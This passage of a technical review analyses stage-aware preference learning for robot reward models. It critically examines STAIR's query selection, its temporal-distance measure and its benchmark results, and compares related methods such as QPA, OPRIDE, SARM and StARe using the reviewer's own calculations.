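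This step isn't quite consistent, since it applies a count for carefully chosen questions to random ones. We can redo the small example with random draws on both sides, never repeating a pair (own calculation). To sort every stage, the program must compare nine particular pairs, the three pairs of neighbours in each of three stages. If it draws only from the 18 same-stage pairs, it needs 17 queries for an even chance of hitting all nine. If it draws from all 66 pairs, it needs 62. Both numbers are higher than the sorting limits, but their ratio is about 3.6, close to the ratio of 66 to 18. So the main claim of Proposition 3 holds up: under a very strong bias, random pairing is less efficient by a factor of roughly the number of stages.

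### When the bias is weaker

Without such a bias, cross-stage answers can help to order the actions within a stage. Suppose the labeller prefers one action from A to an action from B, and prefers that action from B to another action from A. The program can then order the two actions from A without a direct comparison.

Some evidence from language models suggests that comparisons across groups can even be the better choice. Sun and colleagues trained some reward models on comparisons between responses to the same prompt and others on comparisons between responses to different prompts, and the cross-prompt comparisons produced better reward models. The advantage was largest when the responses to each prompt were very similar and shrank as they became more varied, but even then cross-prompt comparisons did no evident harm.

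A prompt isn't a stage, and the reward models also differ in a way that could explain the result. STAIR's theory uses a table, so what the model learns about one action never carries over to another, but in a neural network it often does. If the network learns from a cross-stage comparison that jerky movement is bad, it may lower the reward for jerky movement in every stage.

Most methods also don't draw their pairs at random. Many choose pairs on which several copies of the reward model disagree. Under a strong stage reward bias, the copies should soon all rank pulling above reaching, and these methods would then mostly stop selecting pairs that compare the two. This would make the disadvantage of ignoring stages smaller than Proposition 3 implies. Some disadvantage remains in practice, because selection by disagreement still produced the window-closing pair in which one clip showed the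 window already shut.

### The toy simulation

Luan and colleagues also simulated the simplified task with 101 stages, including a final one, and five actions in each. They drew the within-stage part of each reward at random between 0 and 10, and the stage part at random between 0 and a maximum, $R_{\text{bias}}$, which they varied. The reward model was a table whose entries all started at zero.

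One program drew each action from the whole task, while the other drew a stage first and then two actions from it. Both received answers to 200 queries per epoch for 100 epochs, or 20,000 in total. Luan and colleagues tracked the resulting policy's reward and the error in the estimated rewards. They report that the same-stage program learned more efficiently. They suggest that cross-stage queries provide little information about which action to take in the current stage, especially when the bias is large.

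The chosen sizes make a large gap between the two programs likely (own calculation). In the program that draws from the whole task, only about 158 of the 20,000 queries (0.8%) compare two different actions from the same stage. The other program sometimes draws the same action twice, but about 16,000 of its queries (80%) are useful. Finding the best action in every stage takes at least 404 comparisons, so 158 would not be enough even for a perfect learner if cross-stage answers revealed nothing about the actions.

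With no bias, by contrast, all 505 actions are on a common scale, and each appears in about 79 of the 20,000 queries. The share of these queries that an action wins is a fair estimate of how good it is, whichever stages the other actions come from. Intermediate values of $R_{\text{bias}}$ fall between these cases. At 100, for example, about one in five pairs of stages have stage parts that differ by less than 10, so their rewards can still overlap.

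The simulation favours same-stage selection in other ways too. The same-stage program is given the true stages, whereas STAIR has to estimate them. The competing program draws pairs at random, without using disagreement. And because the stages follow in a fixed order, the constants that same-stage comparisons leave undetermined can't make the policy worse.

### Robot tasks have far fewer stages

The penalty in Proposition 3 depends on the number of stages, and Luan and colleagues divide opening a window into two stages, not 101. If half of the stored clips show reaching and half show pulling, a random pair comes from the same stage half the time, so even under the strongest bias, a perfect filter would save only about half of the queries.

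The saving can be even smaller if most clips come from one stage. Early in training, perhaps 90% of the clips show the arm reaching for the handle, because it rarely gets any further. Then 82% of random pairs already contain two clips from the same stage, but nearly all of these are reaching clips, and only 1% of all random pairs compare two ways of pulling. Removing the cross-stage pairs raises that share to about 1.2%, so very few questions would be about pulling unless the program were designed to select them.

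Random pairing can also work reasonably well compared with a more sophisticated rule. *LEMUR* (2026), a method for learning from several labellers with different priorities, normally draws its pairs at random. One test compared this with choosing the most uncertain pairs from a pool ten times as large. Choosing uncertain pairs brought only a modest gain, and the amount of behaviour each query covered mattered much more than which segments it contained. The uncertainty rule ignored stages, so it could have missed any benefit of a same-stage rule.

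## Tests of same-stage comparisons with simulated labellers

The program in the toy simulation received the true stages. Robot tasks don't come with stages already marked, and people may divide them differently. For example, one person may see fetching a box as a single stage, while another splits it when the robot picks up the box. Luan and colleagues therefore built STAIR on how readily the agent gets from one state to another, which a program can measure without knowing the task.

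### Temporal distance

Their measure is the successor distance, which Myers, Zheng and colleagues introduced in 2024. Suppose the agent starts in state $x$ and follows its current policy $\pi$. The discounted chance of finding it in state $y$ is

$$p(y \mid x) = (1-\gamma)\sum_{k=0}^{\infty}\gamma^k \Pr(s_k = y \mid s_0 = x)$$

where $\gamma$ is slightly below 1, so later visits count less. The distance compares this with the same quantity for an agent that starts in $y$:

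$$d(x,y) = \log\frac{p(y \mid y)}{p(y \mid x)}$$

If the agent always reaches $y$ for the first time after $k$ steps, the distance is $k\log(1/\gamma)$ (own derivation). With $\gamma = 0.99$, the distance is 0.10 for ten steps and 0.40 for forty. If the agent needs ten steps but reaches $y$ in only half of its runs, the distance is 0.79, the same as if it always reached $y$ in 79 steps. Two states are therefore far apart if the agent needs many steps to get from one to the other or often fails to get there.

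Those failures make the distance behave like a measure of stages. An arm that rarely grips the window handle rarely gets from reaching to sliding, so the two stages are far apart. But the formula doesn't include sub-goals, so for a skilled agent the distance mostly measures how many steps separate two states. Once the arm grips reliably, the last state before the grip and the first state after it are only 0.01 apart, while two states forty steps apart within the reaching stage are about 0.40 apart.

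Luan and colleagues wanted a measure that changes with the policy. They considered using the time step at which a state occurred, but that number stays fixed once stored. At step 60, the arm may still be searching for the handle in an early run but have the window half open in a later one.

### How the program learns the distance

A robot's state is a list of continuous measurements, so the robot almost never returns to exactly the same state, and the program can't count visits. Instead, the program trains a neural network by contrastive learning. Each training batch contains pairs $(x_i, y_i)$ of states from the same run, with $y_i$ later than $x_i$. The network gives a score $f(x,y)$ to any two states, and it learns to identify each state's partner among all the candidates in the batch.

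With four pairs, for example, if the true partner scores 2 and the other three score 0, the true partner has a probability of $e^2/(e^2+3)$, or about 0.71. Training raises this probability in both directions, matching each $x$ to its $y$ and each $y$ to its $x$.

The best possible score is $\log p(y \mid x)$ minus a term that depends only on $y$. That term cancels in $f(y,y) - f(x,y)$, which leaves the successor distance. Luan and colleagues give the network the form $f(x,y) = c(y) - d(x,y)$, so they can read the distance directly from $d(x,y)$.

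The program trains this network only on data collected from the agent since the last update, then deletes that data. In the main experiments, it updates the network in every iteration of the training loop.

### Comparing two clips

STAIR needs a distance between clips, not single states. Let the first clip start in $x_1$ and end in $x_H$, and let the second start in $y_1$ and end in $y_H$. The distance between the clips is the average of four distances:

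$$d_{\text{stage}} = \tfrac14\big[d(x_1,y_1) + d(x_H,y_H) + d(x_1,y_H) + d(x_H,y_1)\big]$$

The first two terms are small if the clips start in similar places and end in similar places. The last two are small if there is little movement within either clip, which favours clips that stay within one stage.

All four terms in the formula run from the first clip to the second, so swapping the clips can change the result. For example, an arm easily moves from reaching to sliding but may almost never let go of the handle and back away.

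Luan and colleagues rank same-stage pairs first, based on bounds for this distance. Two clips within one stage are at most $\delta_s$ apart, where $\delta_s$ is the largest distance within a stage. Two clips that cross the same boundary are at least $\delta_c/2$ apart, where $\delta_c$ is the smallest distance between stages. These ranges can overlap, so the order is certain only if $\delta_s < \delta_c/2$ (own derivation). Smooth movement breaks this condition. In the window example, $\delta_s$ is at least 0.40 and $\delta_c$ is about 0.01.

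Clip length also matters, because a long clip can span two stages. Luan and colleagues' expert agents took at most 100 steps to finish tasks such as opening a window. A 50-step clip of a skilled agent can therefore cover half the task, and many clips that start with the agent reaching for the window will end with it sliding the window open.

### The score for a pair

In each session, the program draws a set of candidate pairs at random, scores them and sends the highest-scoring ones to the labeller. The score is the product given earlier, $(c_{\text{stage}} - d_{\text{stage}})(c_{\text{state}} + d_{\text{state}})$, where $c_{\text{stage}}$ is 2 and $c_{\text{state}}$ is 0.1 by default. The disagreement, $d_{\text{state}}$, is the variance across three reward models in the predicted probability that the labeller prefers one clip to the other. Like the distance, $d_{\text{stage}}$, it is scaled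 to run from 0 to 1.

In an invented example, two clips both show the arm reaching for the handle. After scaling, their four distances are 0.1, 0.1, 0.2 and 0.2, which average 0.15. In a second pair, one clip shows reaching and the other shows sliding. Their distances are 0.65, 0.65, 0.9 and 0.4, which average 0.65.

| Pair | Distance | Disagreement | Score with $c_{\text{stage}}=2$ | Score with $c_{\text{stage}}=1$ |
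|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both reaching | 0.15 | 0.3 | 0.74 | 0.34 |
| Reaching and sliding | 0.65 | 0.3 | 0.54 | 0.14 |
| Reaching and sliding | 0.65 | 0.8 | 1.22 | 0.32 |

If the models disagree equally about both pairs, the program selects the reaching pair. Under the default settings, it switches to the cross-stage pair once disagreement on that pair exceeds about 0.45.

With its default settings, STAIR selects clips mainly by disagreement, with a moderate preference for clips that are close in time. The closeness factor ranges from 1 to 2, so distance can at most halve a score. The disagreement factor ranges from 0.1 to 1.1, so disagreement can raise a score as much as elevenfold.

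### The benchmark results

Luan and colleagues published STAIR in the main track of the machine-learning conference NeurIPS 2025. They tested it on simulated tasks from three collections. Six tasks came from MetaWorld and used a robot arm: opening a door, unlocking a door, opening a window, closing a window, opening a faucet and sweeping a block into a hole. One task, pressing a green button, came from RoboDesk. The other three came from DMControl and had no clear stages. One required a two-legged walker to run, and the other two required a four-legged robot to walk and to run.

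The number of queries ranged from 1,000 for the button and the walker to 10,000 or more for sweeping. A scripted labeller answered every query without mistakes. Each method ran five times with different random seeds.

STAIR's competitors were PEBBLE and four other methods:

- RUNE gives the agent a bonus for visiting places where the reward models disagree.
- MRN adjusts the reward model according to how well the agent's value estimates perform.
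- RIME aims to cope with wrong answers.
- QPA asks only about the agent's recent behaviour.

An agent trained on the true reward served as the upper limit.

Luan and colleagues report that STAIR did better than all five competitors on every MetaWorld and RoboDesk task, with success rates close to 100% on most. On the DMControl tasks, it did better than PEBBLE and about as well as the others. The paper shows the comparisons with MRN, RIME and QPA only as learning curves. The labeller in these tests was never wrong, so they gave little indication of RIME's strength, which is handling incorrect labels.

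PEBBLE is the most useful comparison because STAIR adds the temporal distance to much the same training procedure. In these tests, PEBBLE selected pairs by disagreement. Luan and colleagues compared the two on door opening with different numbers of queries. The last column gives an approximate 95% interval for the difference (own calculation, treating the spreads as standard deviations across five runs).

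| Queries | STAIR, success rate | PEBBLE, success rate | Difference in points | Approximate interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 | 52% ± 23 | 20% ± 18 | 32 | 1 to 63 |
| 2,000 | 78% ± 12 | 29% ± 17 | 49 | 27 to 71 |
| 5,000 | 100% ± 0 | 86% ± 13 | 14 | −1 to 30 |
| 10,000 | 100% ± 0.1 | 93% ± 7 | 7 | −1 to 16 |

STAIR's advantage over PEBBLE is clear at 2,000 queries and likely at 500. At 5,000 and 10,000, STAIR's success rate is at or near 100%, and PEBBLE's average is so close that five runs are too few to establish a difference. The intervals are rough because success rates can't exceed 100% and runs in such tasks often succeed or fail almost completely.

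PEBBLE needed between 2,000 and 5,000 queries to reach the 52% that STAIR reached with 500, so STAIR used at most a quarter as many. Opening a door has about two stages, reaching the handle and moving the door, so even a perfect stage filter might only halve the number of queries, as in the earlier estimate for the window. That seems too little to explain the whole gain. The training loop could amplify a small advantage, since a better early reward model leads to better behaviour and more useful clips. Something other than stages could also contribute.

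The rows probably differ in when the agent gets feedback as well as in the number of queries. At the usual rate of 50 queries every 5,000 steps, a budget of 500 queries runs out after about 50,000 steps and a budget of 5,000 after about 500,000. An agent with a small budget therefore gets all its feedback early, when it may barely be able to reach the handle.

### Changing parts of the method

Luan and colleagues tested two variants of STAIR that replace the four-term distance with a measure of overlap, treating each clip as an interval on a line. For example, clips that cover steps 10 to 59 and steps 30 to 79 share 29 of the 69 steps they span, an overlap of 0.42. One variant uses the time step as the position on the line, and the other uses the temporal distance from the start of the run. Both did worse than the full method. Luan and colleagues think a single line can't capture the more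 complex relations between clips.

Updating the temporal distance less often also reduced performance. This supports their decision to make it follow the current policy.

Changing the constants in the score made little difference. With $c_{\text{stage}}$ at 1 or 2 and $c_{\text{state}}$ at 0.1 or 0.5, success ranged from 98.7% to 100% on door opening with 5,000 queries and from 88% to 94% on sweeping with 10,000. Luan and colleagues take this as evidence of robustness. Setting $c_{\text{stage}}$ to 1 makes the filter much stricter, because the most distant pair then always scores 0, however much the models' predictions about it differ, but the stricter filter brought no clear benefit.

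None of these tests used the true stages, though a simulator could supply them, for instance by checking whether the gripper is holding the handle. If choosing comparisons by true stage worked as well as STAIR, the evidence that stages matter would be much stronger. If it worked less well, closeness in time would be helping for some reason other than stages.

### When the labeller makes mistakes

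Luan and colleagues also tried two unreliable scripted labellers. The first gives the wrong answer 10% of the time. The second mixes answers from two sources. One is wrong 20% of the time, and the other is short-sighted, discounting rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step, so that ten of the fifty steps in a clip carry about two thirds of the weight (own calculation).

| Task and labeller | STAIR | PEBBLE | RUNE |
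|---|---|---|---|
| Door opening, 10% errors | 99.9% ± 0.1 | 91% ± 7 | 63% ± 14 |
| Door opening, mixed | 98.5% ± 1.4 | 89% ± 7 | 76% ± 13 |
| Sweeping, 10% errors | 49% ± 15 | 30% ± 12 | 12% ± 6 |
| Sweeping, mixed | 57% ± 11 | 30% ± 14 | 11% ± 9 |

STAIR has the highest average in every row, but its success rate on sweeping falls from 91% with a perfect labeller to 49% with one that makes 10% errors. On door opening, PEBBLE does slightly better with the 10% errors than without them (91% against 86%), a sign that averages of five runs can vary noticeably by chance. This test didn't include RIME, the competing method designed to handle wrong answers.

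Luan and colleagues argue that people find it harder to compare two clips from different stages, but the first labeller errs equally often on every kind of pair. Its errors are therefore also a poor test of STAIR's main idea. A closer test would make the labeller err more often on cross-stage pairs.

### What a scripted labeller can establish

A scripted labeller has no difficulty comparing a reach with a slide, so easier judgements can't explain STAIR's advantage in the main tests. The advantage must come from which comparisons the reward model learns from, which means the choice of pairs can matter even when every answer is correct.

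The benefit could be larger with real labellers. If people make more mistakes on cross-stage pairs, avoiding those pairs would make the answers used to train the reward model more accurate as well as more informative.

It could also be smaller, because a scripted labeller can distinguish two nearly identical clips whose total rewards differ by a thousandth of a point, while a person may see no difference and guess or choose "indistinguishable". Selecting clips that are close together probably produces more pairs like this. The test in which people judged whether STAIR's pairs shared a stage doesn't settle this, since they did not have to say which clip was better.

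### Could recent behaviour explain the gains?

STAIR trains its distance measure on the agent's latest behaviour, so its pairs may be better only because they are more relevant to the current policy. Hu, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Query-Policy Misalignment in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*, argue that many methods waste queries on behaviour the agent no longer shows. Answers about such behaviour may improve the reward model overall but have little effect on what the agent learns next.

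In an illustrative example, an agent has to cross a flat area to reach a goal, using only eight queries about five-step clips. PEBBLE often selected clips from places the current policy no longer visited, whether it chose pairs at random or by disagreement. The agent learned faster when PEBBLE chose only from recent clips.

Hu and colleagues built a method called QPA on this idea. It draws pairs of clips at random from the agent's most recent runs and uses a single reward model. It also takes half of the agent's training data from those runs and cuts each labelled pair into several shorter pairs. In a separate test on three locomotion tasks, Hu and colleagues changed only how PEBBLE chooses clips. The chosen clips became more typical of the current policy, and performance improved considerably. QPA performed worse when 20% or 50% of its queries came from the whole store of past behaviour.

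STAIR could produce a similar effect. If the current policy never passes through the states in an old clip, the learned distance to those states may be large, and the pair would get a lower score. The drop in performance after less frequent updates fits this explanation as well as it fits the one about stages.

Luan and colleagues compared STAIR with QPA, and STAIR did better on the robot-arm tasks. They removed QPA's extra cutting of clips because the other methods had nothing like it. But besides treating stages differently, STAIR also uses disagreement among three reward models, which QPA doesn't. The comparison therefore doesn't show how well disagreement would work if applied only to recent clips.

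Hu and colleagues' own results on robot arms are less striking than those on locomotion:

| Task and number of queries | PEBBLE | QPA |
|---|---|---|
| Door opening, 3,000 | 79.6% ± 39.8 | 84.4% ± 14.5 |
| Drawer opening, 3,000 | 58.4% ± 41.0 | 65.0% ± 43.3 |
| Door unlocking, 2,000 | 74.0% ± 37.7 | 80.2% ± 37.6 |

The gains are five to seven points, with very large spreads. They are weak evidence that recent behaviour matters less for robot arms, because QPA changed the choice of clips only modestly in these tasks. PEBBLE already chose its clips from the last 100 runs, and QPA narrowed this to the last 60 for door opening and the last 30 for the other two tasks. In most of the locomotion tasks, QPA used the last ten.

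PEBBLE's results in the first row also vary widely between runs. The standard deviation is 39.8, close to the maximum of 40.3 possible with an average of 79.6%, which means that four runs succeeded almost completely and one failed (own calculation). One more failure would have lowered the average by about 20 points. This is a reason for caution about the door-opening comparison with STAIR, which also rests on five runs.

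Hu and colleagues measured how likely the current policy was to produce the clips that PEBBLE selected. The same measurement on STAIR's clips would be a simple, direct check of whether they are unusually recent. Restricting both STAIR and PEBBLE to the last ten runs would then show whether temporal distance still helps.

### Why does it work without stages?

STAIR also did better than PEBBLE on the walker and the four-legged robot, although running has no obvious stages. Luan and colleagues suggest that the method creates a curriculum, an order of lessons that follows the agent's progress. Early in training, the four-legged robot falls often, so states before and after a fall are close together. STAIR's questions cover these states, and the agent learns to stay upright. Once it rarely falls, those states move apart, and the questions shift to different ways of moving.

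This account is plausible, but Luan and colleagues don't report how the selected pairs changed during training. It also fits poorly with the idea that temporal distance finds stages. Most people would probably put standing and lying on the ground in different stages, but in this account the temporal distance between them is small because the robot often falls.

If a curriculum helps in tasks without stages, it may help in tasks with them too. An arm that can't yet grip the handle would mostly get questions about reaching, and questions about sliding later. Part of STAIR's advantage on door opening could come from this order rather than from pairing behaviours from the same stage.

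### Other ways of choosing comparisons in 2026

More recent methods choose pairs by what they contribute to the policy, without reference to stages. Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *OPRIDE*, work with a fixed collection of recorded behaviour. They train several reward models and, from each, a value function that estimates how much reward the agent can still expect. They then select the two trajectories $\tau_1$ and $\tau_2$ that maximise

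$$\big|(V_i(\tau_1) - V_j(\tau_1)) - (V_i(\tau_2) - V_j(\tau_2))\big|$$

where $V_i$ and $V_j$ are two of the value functions. Suppose that $V_i$ gives the trajectories values of 10 and 6, while $V_j$ gives them 4 and 7. The first function puts $\tau_1$ ahead by 4 and the second puts it behind by 3, so the expression equals 7. If $V_j$ had given values of 4 and 0, both functions would have put $\tau_1$ ahead by 4 and the expression would be 0, even though their values differ by 6 throughout.

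This rule can favour the comparisons that STAIR avoids (own derivation). If two value functions differ by a constant within each stage, that constant cancels for a same-stage pair but not for a cross-stage pair. The rule would then select cross-stage pairs because it is uncertain how the stages' values compare. Yang and colleagues report strong results on MetaWorld tasks with as few as ten queries, so a method can need few queries without favouring same-stage comparisons. However, their agents learn from existing recordings, so their query counts are hard to compare with STAIR's.

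*UBP2* (2026) describes an agent that learns a model of its surroundings and uses it to plan. While feedback is available, the agent favours plans with high predicted reward or plans that lead to situations it is uncertain about. The program ranks pairs for queries on the same principle, by predicted reward and by the reward model's uncertainty.

Across ten MetaWorld tasks, its success rate averaged over training was 76%, compared with 61% for RUNE and 62% for MRN. Removing only the rule for selecting pairs lowered the average to 69%. Success fell from 36% to 11% on sweeping, but only from 71% to 69% on door opening. These averages include the early part of training, so they can't be compared with STAIR's success rates.

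Another test in *UBP2* replaced this rule with one that selects the pairs whose outcome the reward model predicts with the least certainty. Average success on door opening was then only 0.1%. The model assigns about equal reward to the two clips in such a pair, so choosing clips with similar predicted reward is not enough.

STAIR shares one author, Qing-Shan Jia, with QPA and two, Yiqin Yang and Bo Xu, with OPRIDE. UBP2 comes from a separate group at the University of Toronto, which compared it with RUNE, MRN and a simpler version of UBP2, but not with STAIR. Luan and colleagues have released their code, but no independent replication seems to have appeared.

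## Robot reward models trained on stage labels

Several recent robot systems train directly on stage information, whereas STAIR uses stages only to choose pairs. Most of these robot systems don't ask anyone which of two behaviours is better.

Robot reward models can learn from stage labels because the labels usually have an order. "This frame is in step 3 of 5" places the frame after step 2 and before step 4, so a program can turn the label into a reward by treating forward movement through the steps as progress. "These two clips share a stage" doesn't indicate which behaviour should get more reward, since it stays true when the reward changes sign.

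Same-stage comparisons leave the stage constants unknown. Stage numbers also give the order of these constants, on the assumption that later stages are worth more, but the designers choose how much more.

### From stage boundaries to a progress value

*SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a reward model to help a pair of robot arms fold T-shirts. Earlier models often measured progress by a frame's position in the video. This works well enough for picking up a cup, but flattening a crumpled shirt takes much longer in some demonstrations than in others, so a fully flattened shirt could get a progress value anywhere from 0.2 to 0.8.

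Chen and colleagues therefore had annotators watch demonstrations, in which a person operated the arms, and mark the first and last frame of each stage. One set of 500 demonstrations had five stages. A second set of 200 had eight because the folding was split into separate movements. The team excluded demonstrations that lacked a stage or contained a serious mistake, such as an arm hitting the table hard.

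A program then calculates the average share of time that each stage takes and uses it as the stage's share of the progress.

| Stage | Average share of time | Progress at the end |
|---|---|---|
| Grab the shirt from the pile | 5% | 0.05 |
| Move it to the centre | 5% | 0.10 |
| Flatten it | 25% | 0.35 |
| Fold it | 55% | 0.90 |
| Put it in the corner | 10% | 1.00 |

Within a stage, progress rises in a straight line. If stage $k$ has an average share $\bar\alpha_k$ and runs from frame $s_k$ to frame $e_k$, frame $t$ gets

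$$y_t = P_{k-1} + \bar\alpha_k\,\frac{t-s_k}{e_k-s_k}$$

where $P_{k-1}$ is the progress at the end of the previous stage. A frame halfway through flattening gets 0.10 + 0.125 = 0.225, whether the flattening took ten seconds or sixty.

So people mark the stage boundaries, and the durations of the stages determine how much each is worth. *Grana* (Cao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a later reward model for assembly tasks, gives every stage an equal share instead. With five stages, a flat shirt would then be worth 0.60 instead of 0.35, even if the annotators had marked the same frames.

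SARM learns to predict these values from video and the robot's joint positions. One network predicts the stage, and a second estimates the progress within it. Some training sequences end with a few earlier frames in reverse order, so the model also learns to recognise lost progress. In a test on 36 robot runs, SARM correctly classified 35 as successful, partly successful or failed. When trained without the reversed frames, it classified 30 correctly. ReWiND, a reward model that learns progress from frame positions, classified 27 correctly.

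### Deciding which demonstrations to imitate

The T-shirt experiments used the reward model for imitation, not reinforcement learning. Plain imitation trains a policy to reproduce the demonstrators' actions and gives every action the same weight. Chen and colleagues instead weight each stretch of 25 actions, a little under a second, by the progress $\hat r$ that SARM predicts between its start and its end. The weight is 1 if $\hat r$ is above 0.01 and 0 if it is negative. In between, it is

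$$w = \text{clip}\left(\frac{\hat r-(\mu-2\sigma)}{4\sigma},\,0,\,1\right)$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the running mean and standard deviation of $\hat r$, and "clip" keeps the result between 0 and 1. As an invented example, let the mean be 0.006 and the standard deviation 0.004. A stretch with progress of 0.012 counts fully, one with 0.004 gets a weight of 0.375, and one that loses progress doesn't count at all. A robot that gained 0.01 in every stretch would finish the whole task in about a minute and a half.

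Chen and colleagues applied this to 200 hours of demonstrations, starting from Pi0, a pretrained robot-control model. Each policy had twelve attempts at folding a shirt that was already flat and twelve at the full task, which begins with a crumpled shirt.

| Training | From flat | From crumpled |
|---|---|---|
| Plain imitation, all demonstrations | 1 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
| Plain imitation, only demonstrations under two minutes | 7 of 12 | 0 of 12 |
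| Imitation weighted by ReWiND | 6 of 12 | 3 of 12 |
| Imitation weighted by SARM | 10 of 12 | 8 of 12 |

SARM succeeded on 83% of attempts with flat shirts and 67% with crumpled shirts, against 8% and 0% for plain imitation. For flat shirts, discarding the slow demonstrations achieved much of the gain without stage labels. It had 7 successes to SARM's 10, and twelve attempts are too few to show that SARM is better. For crumpled shirts, the difference between 8 and 0 successes is too large to be explained by chance.

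The comparison with ReWiND is the most informative about stage labels, because both policies used the same weighting rule. A gap as large as 8 against 3 would appear by chance about one time in ten (own calculation, Fisher's exact test). SARM's two-part network also differs from ReWiND's, so the labels may not explain the whole gap.

In a smaller simulated test, Chen and colleagues used SARM as the reward for reinforcement learning. They report that the robot's policy for picking up a cube improved more this way than with further imitation.

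### Stage labels without an order

SARM needs new labels and new training for every task. Its successor, *SARM2* (Chen, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), replaces numbered stages with 21 types of action that recur across tasks, such as pouring. Pouring may come early in one task and late in another, so the type alone doesn't show how far the task has progressed. A separate network provides the direction of progress by learning to predict the share of time remaining until the end.

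The average squared error of the predictions on ten tasks was 0.034 without the action types and 0.026 with them. It fell to 0.020 when the action type also determined how the network combined its specialised parts. Unordered stage information can therefore make a reward model more accurate, as long as the model learns the direction of progress from something else.

### Rules that cut a run into stages

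Xu, Zhai and colleagues (2025), in *STARE-VLA*, do without human annotators. Their method, Stage-Aware Reinforcement or StARe, trains vision-language-action models, which turn camera images and a written instruction into robot movements. All the tests took place in simulators, where a program knows the exact position of the gripper and of every object. For picking up an object and putting it somewhere else, the rules are:

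1. Reaching ends when the gripper touches the object.
2. Grasping ends when the object rises above a small height.
3. Transport ends when the object is within a set distance of its goal.
4. Placing ends when the gripper has let go and the object stays in the goal region.

Each stage produces two signals. The first is a cost, such as the average distance between gripper and object while reaching, or between object and goal during transport. The second is a reward at every step, which uses potential shaping:

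$$r'_t = r_t + \gamma\Phi(s_{t+1}) - \Phi(s_t), \qquad \Phi(s) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(1-d/d_{\max})}}$$

Here $d$ is the distance that matters in the current stage, and $d_{\max}$ is a typical value of that distance. The potential $\Phi$ rises as $d$ shrinks.

This reward does not make later stages worth more than earlier ones. Suppose a 3 cm cube has to travel 20 cm, and placing starts when it is 3 cm from the goal. The potential falls from about 0.70 at the end of transport to 0.50 at the start of placing, because placing uses the size of the cube as its scale. The robot therefore loses about 0.2 when it moves on to the later stage (own calculation). In principle this does no harm, because potential shaping leaves the best policy unchanged. The robot's incentive to progress comes from the reward for finishing the task, while the stage determines which distance is used to calculate the potential.

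### Stage preferences against whole-run preferences

Xu and colleagues use the costs in preference training. They compare StARe with GRAPE, an earlier method that doesn't use a separate reward model. GRAPE takes a successful and a failed run of the same task and makes the successful run's actions more likely. If the failed run went wrong only at the end, when the robot dropped the cube, GRAPE also discourages the reach, even though the reach was good.

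StARe makes same-stage comparisons, reach with reach and place with place, and uses a stage only if the robot completed the one before it. But nobody judges the stages separately. In the published algorithm, each stage gets its label from the whole run, so a good reach in a failed run still counts as the worse of the two reaches.

The cost is supposed to correct for differences in quality. Each stage gets a score $\hat q = q - \lambda \ell$, where $q$ measures how much more likely the stage's actions have become since training began, $\ell$ is the cost and $\lambda$ sets its weight. The loss is $-\log\sigma(\beta(\hat q^+ - \hat q^-))$, where $+$ marks the successful run, $-$ marks the failed one, $\sigma$ is the logistic function and $\beta$ is a constant.

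As written, this formula appears to weight pairs the wrong way round (own derivation). The costs belong to recorded runs, so training can't change them, and they only affect how strongly each pair changes the model. With $\beta = 1$ and equal values of $q$, that strength is 0.50 when the costs are equal. It falls to 0.27 if the successful run's weighted cost is lower by 1, which means it did the stage better, and rises to 0.73 if the cost is higher by 1. Unless the code differs from the formula, the gains probably come from comparing stage by stage rather than from the costs.

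Xu and colleagues tested two pretrained models, OpenVLA and π0.5, on two sets of four simulated tasks. The table gives average success rates.

| Model and task set | Imitation | Whole-run preferences | Stage preferences |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA, SimplerEnv | 41.7% | 43.9% | 51.6% |
| OpenVLA, ManiSkill3 | 15.0% | 18.0% | 20.8% |
| π0.5, SimplerEnv | 57.1% | 53.6% | 60.5% |
| π0.5, ManiSkill3 | 25.6% | 22.6% | 27.7% |

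Stage preferences beat whole-run preferences by 2.8 to 7.7 points. With π0.5, whole-run preferences made the model worse than imitation alone, so stage preferences improved on imitation by only 2 to 3 points. Most of the 7.7-point gain comes from one task, stacking one block on another, where success rose from 22.7% to 43.7%. The other three tasks in that set improved by about 3 points on average.

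The paper's main success rates of 98.0% and 96.4% also depend on online reinforcement learning with the shaped reward. On ManiSkill3, StARe's reinforcement learning reached 93.4% without preference training, while an earlier method without stage rewards reached 70.5%. This gain is much larger than the gain from stage preferences, but the shaped reward includes exact distances, which stage labels do not.

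### Fast, careless work

Turning stage labels into a reward usually assumes that the stages have a fixed order, that annotators agree on the boundaries, and that progress is the same as value.

The first assumption suits T-shirt folding, especially after the team has discarded every demonstration that doesn't follow the sequence. Chen and colleagues also tried SARM on unloading dishes from a rack, where the number of dishes varies and the robot may or may not pass a dish from one arm to the other. SARM classified 30 of 36 runs correctly and ReWiND classified 28, a much smaller lead than on T-shirts.

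Stage boundaries determine each frame's value. If one annotator considers a shirt flat and another would keep smoothing it, the same frame gets 0.35 under the first annotator's labels and a lower value under the second's.

The third assumption can fail even when everyone agrees on the stages. Suppose one person folds a flat shirt in 40 seconds and leaves a sleeve sticking out, while another takes 80 seconds to fold the same shirt neatly. Both go through every stage in order, so both demonstrations stay in the data. Folding is worth 0.55, so the careless folder gets about 0.0115 per stretch of 25 actions and the careful one about 0.0057. With the mean and standard deviation from the earlier example, the careless folding gets a weight of 1 and the careful folding gets 0.48 (own calculation).

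SARM predicts progress from images, so its values won't match the labels exactly, but it can't learn from the labels that the sleeve matters. Someone asked "which is better?" could choose the neat shirt. In the T-shirt data, the faster demonstrations were probably also more skilful, since discarding slow ones also improved plain imitation.

Stage boundaries also don't show failures within a stage. Cao and colleagues describe a robot assembling a model aeroplane in nine stages. About 8 seconds into the seventh stage, it drops a screw, then picks up a drill and brings it to the empty hole. It starts to recover 27 seconds into the stage and finishes the stage at 37 seconds. Labels that rise steadily between boundaries would mark the stage as 73% complete just before the recovery, when the screw is still not in (own calculation).

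Cao and colleagues therefore have annotators mark poor execution and setbacks as well as stage boundaries. A setback resets progress within the current stage to zero but keeps the credit for earlier stages. To test these labels, they trained an existing reward model, RoboMeter, on them and checked how often it scored a well-executed moment above a poorly executed one from the same stage of another run. It did so 84% of the time on the aeroplane and 87% on a model car, compared with 64% and 76% after training on RoboMeter's original targets. Each task had only 12 poorly executed moments, so these figures are rough.

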